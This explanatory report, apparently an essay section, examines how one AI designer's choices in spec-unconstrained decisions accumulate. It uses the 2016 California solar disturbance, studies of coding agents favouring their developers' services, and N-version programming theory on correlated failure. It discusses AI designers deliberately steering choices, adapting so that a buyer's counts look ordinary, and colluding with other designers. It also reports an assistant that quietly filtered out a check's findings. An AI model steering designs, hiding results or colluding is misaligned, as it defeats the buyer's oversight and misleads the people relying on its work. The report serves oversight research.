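# Using several independent AI designers to limit the influence of any one

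## How one AI designer's influence builds up and what a second designer should change

AI systems now design software, circuits and equipment that people use, and one system can produce a large share of what an organisation builds. A design's specification and tests rule out some answers but accept many others, so the designer still has choices to make. An AI system that keeps making those choices can shape a whole network of equipment or body of code without ever submitting a design that deserves rejection. One proposed remedy is to use several AI designers, in the expectation that they will choose differently, expose one another's habits, or at least remain replaceable. Engineers tried versions of this idea with human designers decades before AI systems could design anything.

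Suppose an electric utility approves a thousand control components for small solar and battery plants over six years, and one AI system designed them all. The specification requires each controller to keep its plant connected when the grid voltage dips briefly, and to return the plant to full output afterwards. It leaves open whether the plant should keep feeding current during the dip and how long the return may take, so the AI system has to choose. In nine designs out of ten, it has the plant stop feeding current and return to full output over two minutes. Every controller passes its tests, and each runs a plant of about one megawatt, too small for its loss to matter to the grid. Then a tree falls on a transmission line, the voltage dips across the region for a twentieth of a second, and the grid loses about 900 megawatts of supply at once.

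The utility is invented, but something similar happened on California's grid on 16 August 2016, with human designers. A wildfire caused a fault on a 500-kilovolt line. The fault cleared in about 42 milliseconds, but solar farms across Southern California stopped supplying nearly 1,200 megawatts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces the continent's grid reliability standards, investigated. According to its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the fault had not cut off any of these farms. Their inverters, the devices that turn a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, had stopped supplying power because of their settings.

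About 700 megawatts of generation was lost because inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency. The fault distorted the voltage waveform, and the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from it, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds of such a reading. When manufacturers replayed recordings of the fault into their inverters, one particular model made the same error. About 450 megawatts more was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but supplies no current while the voltage is more than 10% above or below normal. The reliability standard prohibited generators from tripping within a certain voltage range, but some manufacturers and owners thought it allowed generators to stop supplying current temporarily within that range.

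Events of this kind have continued. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) reports more than 15,000 megawatts of unexpected losses in major events since 2016, none of which the industry's planning studies had predicted. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) records that engineers from the western grid's reliability body, at a Texas working group, still traced such disturbances to settings rather than to any basic limit of the equipment.

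### What the tests leave open

An *AI designer* is an AI system that produces designs (code, circuits, plans for equipment) which people or tests then approve. The *acceptance criteria* are the specification, tests and reviews that a design must pass before anyone uses it. Much can depend on these criteria. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes how up to 64 agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. In 11 days they translated 535,496 lines from one programming language into another. They generated more than a million lines, which went into production after passing Bun's existing test suite.

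Bun's tests were written before the rewrite, but sometimes the designer also drafts the criteria. In six of the student software projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, AI agents had committed every specification. With GitHub's Spec Kit, the agent drafts the specification from a short description and the developer reviews it. The designer's choices then already shape the specification that was supposed to constrain them.

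An *unspecified choice* is a decision that the acceptance criteria leave open, so that several answers would pass. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example. A coding agent has to add a function that looks up a task and returns its record, and the test accepts the record's identifier as either the number 1 or the text "1". Other unspecified choices are large. In an example from *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), a developer who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a way of deploying the app, with no record of why each was chosen. Developers often hand over such decisions without realising it, according to *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026). In an anecdote in Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift* (2026), a developer discovered one by chance. The developer had asked an assistant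 for a simple automatic check on code, later noticed an unfamiliar constant scrolling past, and found that the assistant had built a filter around the check that quietly discarded some of its findings.

A *lean* is a designer's steady tendency to settle unspecified choices in one direction, whether or not it has any aim in doing so. Konrad and colleagues argue that, without explicit rules, coding agents fall back on whatever their training data made most likely. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured a lean towards cloud services affiliated with the model's own developer. Early choices can also become precedents. Existing code, as Zhu and colleagues point out, shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why, so an agent extending it cannot tell a requirement from a habit.

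*Cumulative influence* is the joint effect of one designer's unspecified choices across many separately approved designs, and it can matter even when each choice is harmless. For example, grid operators hold enough generation in reserve to cover the largest single loss they plan for. Hundreds of small plants pausing together may exceed that reserve, even though one pausing alone would have little effect. The Midwest Reliability Organization notes in *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* that real plants are individually small but their combined behaviour can cause large-scale problems.

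Even a careful reviewer cannot see this kind of pattern by reviewing designs one at a time. The reviewer checks whether each design meets its criteria, and when the criteria leave a choice open, either option passes. Suppose a choice has two acceptable answers, A and B, and a neutral designer picks A half the time while a leaning designer picks it 60 percent of the time. Seeing A in one design multiplies the odds that the designer is the leaning one by only 1.2 (0.6/0.5), which is very weak evidence. Across a thousand designs, the leaning designer produces about 600 As and the neutral one about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16 if the choices are independent. That difference is enough to tell them apart, but someone has to know to count this choice among the thousands in each design. They also need a baseline, because a neutral designer might not split its choices evenly, and 60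 percent might just be good engineering. Another designer's record on similar jobs is one of the few places a baseline could come from.

Real reviewers are probably even worse at catching patterns than this idealised one. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people who inspect individual code changes mostly find surface defects and style issues, and that a system's long-term shape needs its own documents and reviews. Passing tests is also weak evidence that a change respects a project's design constraints, as *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research.

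### Flaws, leans and steering

People who worry about relying on one AI designer may have different problems in mind, and a solution to one may not help with another.

A shared flaw is a mistake that recurs across many designs, like the misread frequency of 2016. Nobody defends it once it is found. The remedy is to find it and correct it everywhere, and until then to avoid having every component fail on the same day. The manufacturer in the California case agreed to have its inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, long enough for a distorted waveform to pass. A second designer helps with shared flaws if it makes different mistakes.

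An unintended lean involves no mistake in any single design. The engineers who had their inverters pause during a voltage dip could point to a reading of the standard that permitted it, and the trouble arose because so many inverters paused. Correcting designs one by one makes little sense when each is acceptable. The buyer can instead specify what the design must do, and NERC took a step toward this when it recommended that pausing inverters restore their output within five seconds. The buyer can also leave the choice open and divide the work among designers with different habits.

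Deliberate steering means that the designer settles unspecified choices to achieve some aim. The aim might come from the designer's training, its developer, or an intruder who has tampered with it. Unlike a bias with no aim behind it, steering can adapt. If the buyer specifies one choice, the designer can move to another that remains open, and if the buyer starts counting one kind of choice, the designer can keep that count looking ordinary. A second designer helps against steering only if it won't go along with the first, so the buyer has to consider that the two might cooperate.

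The inverter case also shows that one event can involve more than one category. The misreading of the frequency was a flaw, but the inverters acted on it within 10 milliseconds because their makers believed the standard required an instant trip below 57 hertz, when it only permitted one. Two interpretations of that standard, one about frequency and one about voltage, account for most of the lost power.

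Buyers can bring in more than one designer in four main ways. In duplication, several designers do the same job, so that their results can be compared or run side by side. In division, designers do different jobs, or different parts of one job, so that none of them shapes the whole. In dual sourcing, the buyer keeps two qualified suppliers for the same item and can move orders between them. Interchangeability means building to common interfaces, so that one maker's component can replace another's without changes to the rest of the system.

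Some developers already use several AI designers, though for other reasons. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 41 percent used different models at different stages of a job, such as planning and implementation. Users of free plans did so more often, which suggests usage limits were a major reason. Using several models to limit the influence of any one is more demanding and rests on more assumptions.

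### The argument in six premises

The case for several designers runs as follows. If all six premises hold, adding a designer should reduce the first one's cumulative influence.

1. Acceptance criteria leave real choices open. "Real" means that the options differ in something people care about, such as what a plant does during a voltage dip. If specifications and tests pinned down everything of consequence, a lean would have nothing to work on.

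2. One designer settles those choices in a consistent direction. Choices that scattered at random would largely cancel out over a thousand designs. The consistency may be narrow, confined to one kind of component, and still matter if that component is everywhere.

3. Another designer would settle them differently. The 2016 event is a warning against taking this for granted. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists ten inverter manufacturers in the data on the event, yet most inverters then in service had the same voltage setting for momentary cessation. Many manufacturers had taken their default settings from one standard, written for small generators on local distribution lines, and the certificate that solar developers needed tested inverters against it. Separate companies do not guarantee separate habits. The corresponding assumption about errors, that separately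 written programs fail independently, is the one that John Knight and Nancy Leveson put to a well-known test in 1986.

4. Somebody notices the difference, or the second designer's work dilutes the first one's share. Noticing requires a comparison, and someone with the time to make it. Dilution needs neither, and its size is easy to work out. Let the first designer choose answer A in a fraction *p* of its designs and the second in a fraction *q*, and let the second designer take a share *s* of the jobs. The overall fraction of A falls from *p* to (1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*, a drop of *s*(*p* − *q*). If the invented utility had given half its controllers to a designer that chose the pause only half the time, the share that pause would have fallen from 90 to 70 percent. With a second designer that also chose it nine times in ten, the share would not have moved at all.

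5. The designers do not coordinate. Two designers that differ by habit could still settle on the same choices if both had a reason to and some way of managing it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that buyers can readily prevent such collusion by keeping the systems diverse, an optimistic view that needs checking against evidence.

6. The buyer can in fact replace one designer with another. A second name on the list of suppliers is worth little if the installed equipment works only with the first one's designs. After the 2016 event, one manufacturer indicated that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification, or possibly replacement, before they could keep feeding current through a deep voltage dip. Some of the other inverters in service had outlived their manufacturers.

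How much each premise matters depends on the worry. If the worry is a shared flaw, the benefit of a second designer depends almost entirely on whether it errs in different places, and coordination matters little. If the worry is an unintended lean, the size of the benefit depends on how much the designers' habits differ, as the formula for dilution shows. Coordination matters much only if the worry is deliberate steering, which is also where the evidence is hardest to interpret. Two designers that keep giving the same answer may have learned it from the same material or may be cooperating, and the designs alone often won't show which. A buyer who mistakes resemblance for cooperation might cut the channels between the two systems without changing their answers.

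## Choices that specifications leave to the designer

The case for several designers rests on the premises that acceptance criteria leave real choices open and that one designer settles those choices in a consistent direction. Nearly all the relevant measurements come from coding agents. Code suits this purpose because a program usually has to name any outside service or library it uses, so researchers can count the names across thousands of programs.

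A researcher asked Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash to debug a small voice-control program, and the model rewrote it, replacing the open-source speech library Dragonfly with Google's paid speech recognition service. GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same request, fixed the bug and left Dragonfly in place. This chance observation led to an early study, *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 30 kinds of application, each of which at least five services could handle. When the models wrote code from scratch, they concentrated on a few providers, mostly Google and Amazon. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google in 98.6 percent of its speech recognition programs. When the models edited existing code, they replaced the user's service in 2 percent of cases, and 87 percent of the people in a small test accepted such code without noticing the change.

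Smaller decisions varied just as little. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models several hundred Python tasks, and all eight used the same three libraries most often. At least one model loaded NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The models also started five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 pairings of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a language built for speed and memory safety. When asked which language would suit each project best, the models named the one they used most in only 7 of the 40 pairings, so a designer's stated preferences are apparently a poor guide to its choices.

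Both studies support the second premise, but neither had a good baseline. If every model loads NumPy, swapping one model for another doesn't remove the habit. A model that keeps choosing Google may only reflect how common Google's services are.

### Measuring a lean against unaffiliated models

Catal and colleagues built the benchmark VIBench to measure how much models favour their own developers' ecosystems. It has 20 scenarios, such as storing files, translating text or passing messages between programs. In each, several providers document a service that would do the job, and the prompt doesn't say which to use. Ten of the 13 models have ties to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba or the Microsoft and OpenAI partnership. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, provide a baseline because their developers sell none of the services in question.

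To measure a model's bias, let *p*(*s*) be the share of its programs in scenario *s* that use its affiliated provider, and *c*(*s*) the share of the controls' programs in that scenario that use the same provider. A program that uses *k* providers counts as 1/*k* for each. The bias is the average of *p*(*s*) − *c*(*s*) over the scenarios, weighted by how many programs the model wrote in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, used Google in 47.0 percent of its programs. The controls used Google in 32.0, 33.7 and 18.9 percent of theirs, an average of 28.2 percent, so the bias is 18.8 percentage points.

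Catal and colleagues ran the test in two settings. In direct generation, the model answers a single prompt. Thirteen models each did 80 tasks, with three styles of prompt and five repetitions, and produced 15,600 programs in all. In agent work, the model uses tools to build a ten-file project. Ten of the models did this, in 2,000 runs. The table gives each affiliated model's bias in percentage points; a dash means the model did no agent work.

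| Model | Affiliated provider | Direct generation | Agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
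| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | – |

In direct generation, six of the ten biases are positive and statistically significant, and two are significantly negative. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Google almost four times as often as Amazon. In agent work, all seven biases are positive, and six are larger than in direct generation. This is a concern for developers who hand over whole projects, because the bias was strongest where they see the least of the intermediate work.

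The small biases deserve less trust than the large ones. The controls differ widely in agent work, where Mistral's model used Google in 41.8 percent of the core files and xAI's model did so in 17.8 percent, although neither company has a tie to Google. GPT-5.4 used Microsoft or OpenAI services 26.8 percent of the time in agent work, for a bias of 6.9 points, but DeepSeek's model used them 25.2 percent of the time. The significance tests resample the programs but keep the same three controls, so they don't measure how much the result depends on which unaffiliated models serve as controls. When Catal and colleagues repeated the agent runs with different agent software, the IBM and Alibaba effects roughly vanished, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias stayed at 37.2 points and Nova Pro's at 22.9.

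These biases also shift with the wording of the task. Some prompts listed documented alternatives in random order. In direct generation, the list reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias from 30.9 points to slightly below zero, but in agent work it made no difference to that model. Affiliated models doing agent work chose their own provider 67.3 percent of the time when it came first in the list and 30.2 percent when it came last. Whoever writes the list of options may influence the choice as much as the company that trained the model.

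### How an early choice spreads through a project

Each ten-file project in VIBench ends with four files that don't depend on the earlier choice of provider. In the messaging project, for example, the first files send and receive messages, and the last four summarise results, check text for unsafe content, translate it and store records. A program can send messages through Google and translate them through Amazon.

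The models tended to keep their first choice in later files. In 149 of 197 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, and in those runs Google's share of the later files was 90.3 percent. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.4 Mini was 79.3 percent.

The 90.3 percent overstates the effect of the first file, because Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 71.4 percent of its core files overall and would have used it in many of the later files anyway. Qwen 3.6 Plus provides stronger evidence. It used Alibaba in only 4.4 percent of its core files, but in the nine runs where the first file used Alibaba, 77.8 percent of the later files did too. Nine runs is a small sample, but a general preference for Alibaba can't easily explain such a high share. There is also an innocent reason to stick with one provider, since it means one account, one bill and one set of credentials. A human engineer might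 do the same, but would ideally check first whether the original choice was right.

Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to software projects. Only 1.3 percent of them, about 350, added a new library to the project, and the libraries the agents used were surprisingly diverse. This seems at first to count against the first premise, but persistence helps to explain it. In an established project, agents rarely need to choose a library because someone has already chosen one. The designer has the most freedom at the start, when there is little code to copy, and choices made then also affect the most later work. Even an agent that adds no libraries, however, still decides how to structure the code it writes.

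### Comparing one company's agent with another's

VIBench included no Anthropic model, but Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compares Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex. Amplifying measures how often coding agents choose developers' tools and sells the results to the tools' makers, so it has a commercial interest in those choices seeming important. In March 2026 it put 60 open-ended questions to both agents inside five sample projects, three times each, without naming any tool. This produced 1,452 usable picks in 12 categories.

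The two agents had the same most frequent pick in seven of the 12 categories. In one of those, collecting logs, the pick was Grafana. In the other six it was custom code, meaning that the agent would write the feature itself instead of using an existing product. Agreeing on custom code is a weak form of agreement, because two agents that each write their own permission system may write very different ones, each involving many more choices that the specification doesn't settle.

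The best-known gaps involve products that the agents' own developers had bought. For switching features on and off, Codex picked Statsig, which OpenAI had acquired, in 27 percent of its 75 answers. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28 percent of its answers but never picked it. For running JavaScript, Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic had acquired, in 63 percent of 30 answers, compared with 13 percent for Codex. Amplifying calls these gaps correlational, and its other results support that description because they include gaps larger than the one for Statsig in products that neither developer owns. Codex picked Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code on Cloudflare's servers, in 49 percent of the relevant answers, compared with 9 percent for Claude Code. Claude Code picked Twilio for text messages in 59 percent, compared with 25 percent for Codex.

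Models from the same company can be very consistent in the tools they pick. In February 2026, Ong and Vikati collected 2,073 picks from three Claude models for *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026). The models picked GitHub Actions 94 percent of the time for automated building and testing, and Stripe 91 percent of the time for payments. Rewording a question usually didn't change their answer.

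A new model can change the lean, though. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats the February questions on two later models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Custom code made up 11 percent of picks for the older Sonnet 4.5, 21.4 percent for Fable 5 and 20.5 percent for Opus 4.8. For caches, which store recent results so that a program needn't compute them again, the share rose from zero for Sonnet 4.5 to 57 percent for Fable 5. The two newer models agreed 95 percent of the time on whether to build or buy, but only 80 percent of the time on the exact tool. A buyer who has measured one model's lean may have to measure it again after an upgrade, and everyone else who upgrades gets the new lean too.

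Agents from different developers agree less often, but perhaps not by much. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati 2026) compared Anthropic's Sonnet 5 with models from two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, in July 2026. On the same question in English, any two of the three gave the same top pick 59 to 63 percent of the time. When asked the same question twice, Sonnet 5 repeated its own top pick 79 percent of the time, Kimi K3 70 percent and GLM-5.2 65 percent. On this rough comparison, replacing GLM-5.2 with another company's model would change the top pick only slightly more often than asking GLM-5.2 again. Chinese vendors received under 2 percent of the picks when the question was in English and 20 to 31 percent when it was in Chinese. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a developer writing in Chinese may well have customers in China, where some Western services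 don't work. But it also means that a preference measured with one set of prompts may not hold with another.

### Popularity, affiliation and intent

None of these counts shows why a designer favors certain services. The simplest explanation is that a model picks whatever appeared most often in its training data. Market share is a poor guide to how often a service appeared there. Zhang and colleagues cite a report giving Microsoft's Azure 23 percent of the cloud market, but only 2 percent of the cloud-hosting programs in their test used it. Catal and colleagues subtract the controls, which removes the effect of popularity that all the models have absorbed, but not the effect of differences between their training sets. Google may have trained Gemini on more examples of its own services, and the programs would look the same whether it did so by accident or on purpose.

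Commercial affiliation can also influence an agent's recommendations through the product around the model. Ong and Vikati asked the three agents which company's language model an application should use. Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never named their own makers in English, but did so in about half their Chinese answers. Each agent ran inside its maker's software, with standing instructions that Ong and Vikati couldn't see, so the instructions, rather than the model, might explain the preference. A later benchmark from Amplifying (2026) found that Dots, an OpenAI agent, builds apps on OpenAI's platform by default, which a company can arrange even if the model has no preference.

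Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but by Amplifying's account the training data of Opus 4.6 ends in August 2025, so the model can't have learned of the purchase from that data. Bun may already have been prominent in its training, or something in Claude Code's instructions may have favoured it. Either explanation is more likely than the model reasoning that it should help its owner's new subsidiary.

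*Value Leakage* (2026) used a different kind of test and found evidence of something closer to a preference. Three agents graded answers labelled with the name of the model behind them. All three favoured answers labelled as the work of more capable models. Among models of similar capability, Claude Code favoured Anthropic's label, and Codex showed some bias towards OpenAI's. But Alibaba's Qwen Agent, whose own models were not among the labels, also favoured Anthropic's. The paper acknowledges that each agent may simply believe its own company's model is better.

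A sharper experiment would use two invented services with equally good documentation, tell the agent that its developer owns one of them, and then swap the ownership. Because the services would be new, popularity in training data could not affect the result. A shift in the agent's picks would show that ownership itself mattered, but not whether the agent was pursuing an aim or had learned to associate its developer with quality. Catal and colleagues say explicitly that their own results are not evidence of intent.

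If a buyer worries that too much will end up on one company's cloud, it matters little why a designer favors that cloud, because the concentration is the same. The reason matters more for predicting what the designer will do once someone starts counting its choices, since only a designer that was steering deliberately would adapt to the count.

### Hardware and other physical design

There seem to be no comparable measurements for hardware or any other physical design. The nearest evidence is *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026), in which three models designed circuits for 202 tasks, using six ways of describing hardware and two kinds of reconfigurable chip. On one of the chips, the models' designs outperformed the reference solutions because their circuits were smaller. This could reflect a tendency towards simplicity that several models share. But the experiment measured whether the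 circuits worked and how efficient they were, not what each model did when several designs were equally acceptable.

The software figures are a weak guide here because they mostly count brand names, while the choices that mattered on California's grid in 2016 were voltage limits and delays. The invented utility's designer made its plants pause nine times out of ten, but no one has measured a comparable rate for real models. It would be fairly easy to do so by giving several models the same controller specification a few hundred times and recording what each design does during a voltage dip.

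## What it means for two designers to be independent

People who argue for using several designers assume that a second designer would settle open choices differently from the first. They often say the designers should be "independent", but they use the word for at least five properties. Two designers might have separate owners, work without communicating, fail on unrelated inputs, have unrelated habits, or have nothing to gain from each other's success. A pair can have any one of these properties without the others.

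### Five kinds of independence

Two designers are independent in *organisation* if different people own, manage and fund them. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, similarly treats checkers as independent if they are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two firms can meet all three conditions while licensing the same AI model, and so share its blind spots. If their engineers also exchange information, and both firms profit from wider use of the model, they are independent only in ownership.

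Independence of *development* means that neither designer learns anything about the other's work while doing its own. Suppose a buyer runs two copies of one model on sealed computers and asks each for a controller. No information can pass between the copies, but they share an owner, weak spots, habits and whatever aims their training gave them.

Independence of *failure* is a statistical property. Two versions of a design fail independently if learning that one failed on some input, without learning which input, doesn't change the probability that the other failed on it. A single team could in principle achieve this by writing two versions side by side, using methods whose weak spots are unrelated. But both versions would still come from one employer, and the team would still make many of the choices left open by the specification the same way in both.

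Two designers are independent in *lean* if knowing how one usually settles a choice doesn't help predict how the other usually does. Models from one company can differ on particular choices, as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 did over whether to write a cache from scratch. The two models might still fail on the same inputs.

Finally, two designers are independent in *interest* if neither gains when the other gets its way. Two teams at one company that compete for a single bonus have good reason to expose each other's mistakes, but they may not recognise them if they learned from the same manual and talk every day. In 2016, most inverter manufacturers used the same voltage setting even though they were rivals.

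A buyer can arrange separate organisations with a contract and separate development by cutting a network connection. But these measures are only indirect ways of getting the other three properties, and the buyer usually wants one of those. Independence of failure protects against shared flaws, independence of lean against accumulating habits, and independence of interest against deliberate steering.

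Ghanem concludes that people should measure independence for each pair instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. When one model checks another's work, Ghanem suggests dividing the checker's miss rate on flaws the designing model made by its miss rate on flaws engineers planted. If the checker misses 30 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second, the ratio is 3, whereas independent failures would give 1. The same model might be a good check on one designer and a poor check on another. A human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before looking at the design may also no longer judge it independently.

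Two designers can produce work that looks different and still make the same mistakes, so visible differences are an unreliable sign of independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. The programs varied in structure, yet the models frequently failed on the same inputs.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found something similar outside programming. They measured how far the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts differed in meaning, and how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Shared errors averaged 0.141 for the pairs whose open-ended answers were most alike and 0.139 for the pairs whose answers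 differed most. A measure of how much two models' texts share when a program compresses them together predicted shared errors better. The average fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs on this measure to 0.086 for the most distant. Differences between texts can therefore help predict shared errors, but the useful differences are not necessarily the ones a reader would notice.

### Why separately written versions fail together

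Teams can work in perfect isolation and still write programs that don't fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for N-version programming, in which several programs written from one specification run together and vote. Early users of the method had tended to assume that the programs would fail independently if the teams never communicated.

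Developers working from the same specification could write many different programs, some more likely than others. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the probability that a program drawn at random according to these likelihoods fails on *x*. When a program drawn this way runs on a random input from everyday use, it fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty weighted by how often each input occurs.

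Next, draw two programs separately and run both on the same input. Because the draws are separate, both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). This is the step that uses independence of development. Averaging over inputs gives the chance that the two fail together:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The equation is the definition of variance, rearranged. The term (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate we would expect if failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard.

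Suppose θ is 0.001 on 90 percent of inputs and 0.091 on the other 10 percent. A single version then fails 1 percent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 0.00083, roughly eight times as high.

In this example, 91 percent of a version's failures happen on the hard tenth of inputs. So when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the chance that the other version fails on it rises from 1 percent to about 8 percent. The failures are correlated because the developers found the same things difficult, even though they didn't communicate.

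Difficulty can be much more uneven than this. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example where 99 percent of inputs never cause a failure and each of the rest causes between 10 and 70 percent of programs to fail. A single version fails with probability 0.0058, and two versions fail together with probability 0.0037, over a hundred times the probability if they failed independently. Adding the second version doubles the cost of the work but removes only about a third of the failures.

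Hard inputs can come from the specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that specifications are finite and sometimes ambiguous, and that programmers with the same training tend to misread them in the same way. The hard input in California in 2016 was a distorted voltage waveform, which the inverters' designers had apparently not thought much about.

In this model, the reliability of two versions does not determine whether they fail independently. Two versions that each fail on half of all inputs fail independently if every input is equally hard, and two excellent versions can be strongly dependent if their rare failures occur on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee warn against treating a low rate of joint failure as a sign of independence.

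They also worked out what this means for voting. In one of their examples, each version fails about twice in 10,000 runs, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of versions to fail. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen versions to reach that rate. Voting makes things worse on any input where most versions fail. When 60 percent of versions fail on an input, a majority vote among three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

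All these results are averages over the versions that developers might have written. A particular pair might never fail together, or might fail together every time. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that a buyer can't assume a level of dependence and has to measure it.

Nobody could measure θ(*x*) for a real project with human developers, because that would mean commissioning the same program dozens of times. Repeated commissions are much cheaper with AI designers. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by requesting up to 2,000 programs per model, although they had to use small programming exercises with known answers.

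### Making different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both versions come from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the developers use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, and the chance that both versions fail becomes

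E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when each method tends to do badly where the other does well. Two versions can then fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the worked example, suppose the second designer also finds a tenth of the inputs hard, though not necessarily the same tenth, with the same two difficulty levels. Each version still fails 1 percent of the time. How often both fail together depends on how much the two hard tenths overlap.

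| Share of the second designer's hard inputs that are also hard for the first | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00083 | 8.3 times |
| Half | 0.00042 | 4.2 times |
| One tenth | 0.00010 | Equal |
| None | 0.00002 | One fifth |

Two designers are exactly independent only when their overlap is what chance would produce. A buyer wants as little overlap as possible, so exact independence has no special status as a target.

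*Forced diversity* means making designers use different methods, languages or tools, in the hope that they will find different inputs hard. The product of any two numbers is never more than the average of their squares. Applied to θ₁ and θ₂ on every input, this means that the versions in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average for the two unmixed pairs. So if the system works whenever at least one version does, and a buyer has no idea which of two methods is better, using both is on average at least as reliable as using one method for both versions.

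The argument is weaker if the buyer knows which method is better. Suppose the second designer fails on a tenth of all inputs and is equally likely to fail on each one. Its failures are then independent of the first designer's, but one version from each designer would fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions from the first designer would fail together slightly less often, with probability 0.00083.

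Littlewood and colleagues report that a majority vote among three versions, each built with a different but equally reliable method, can do worse than a vote among three versions built with the same method. Negative covariance is also hard to find in practice. The one instance they cite comes from an experiment with planted errors, which they call rather contrived, and they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

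The main practical difficulty is that people rarely know which inputs a design method makes hard to handle correctly. Telling one AI designer to write in Rust and another in Python will change the code, but both may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the specification in the same way.

Developing two versions in complete isolation isn't always best. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, consider a manager who finds an error in the specification and sends a correction to both teams. The correction removes a mistake that both would have made, but it may also lead them to see the rest of the problem in the same way. Each version becomes less likely to fail, but if one does fail, the other may be more likely to fail with it. Whether the correction is worth sending depends on which effect is larger. They also show that letting one team's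 development depend on the other's can improve reliability if it steers the second team away from the first team's weak spots. This requires some information to pass between them, so a buyer who cuts every channel between two designers to prevent cooperation may also lose a way of making them fail differently.

### Three or more designers

The joint failure rate fully describes how two designers' failures overlap. In larger groups, the rate for every pair can be the same while the rate at which three or more designers fail together differs. Suppose each of three designers fails on 10 jobs in 100, and each pair fails together on 2. The table shows two ways this could happen.

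| Out of 100 jobs | No job defeats all three | Two jobs defeat all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fails | 76 | 74 |
| Exactly one designer fails | 18 | 24 |
| Exactly two fail | 6 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0 | 2 |

Every pairwise correlation is the same in both columns, so no calculation based only on pairs can distinguish them. Which column is better depends on how the buyer uses the designers. If a test can pick out a correct design whenever there is one, the left column is better, because at least one designer always succeeds. If the buyer has no such test and goes with the majority, the right column is better, because the majority is wrong on 2 jobs instead of 6.

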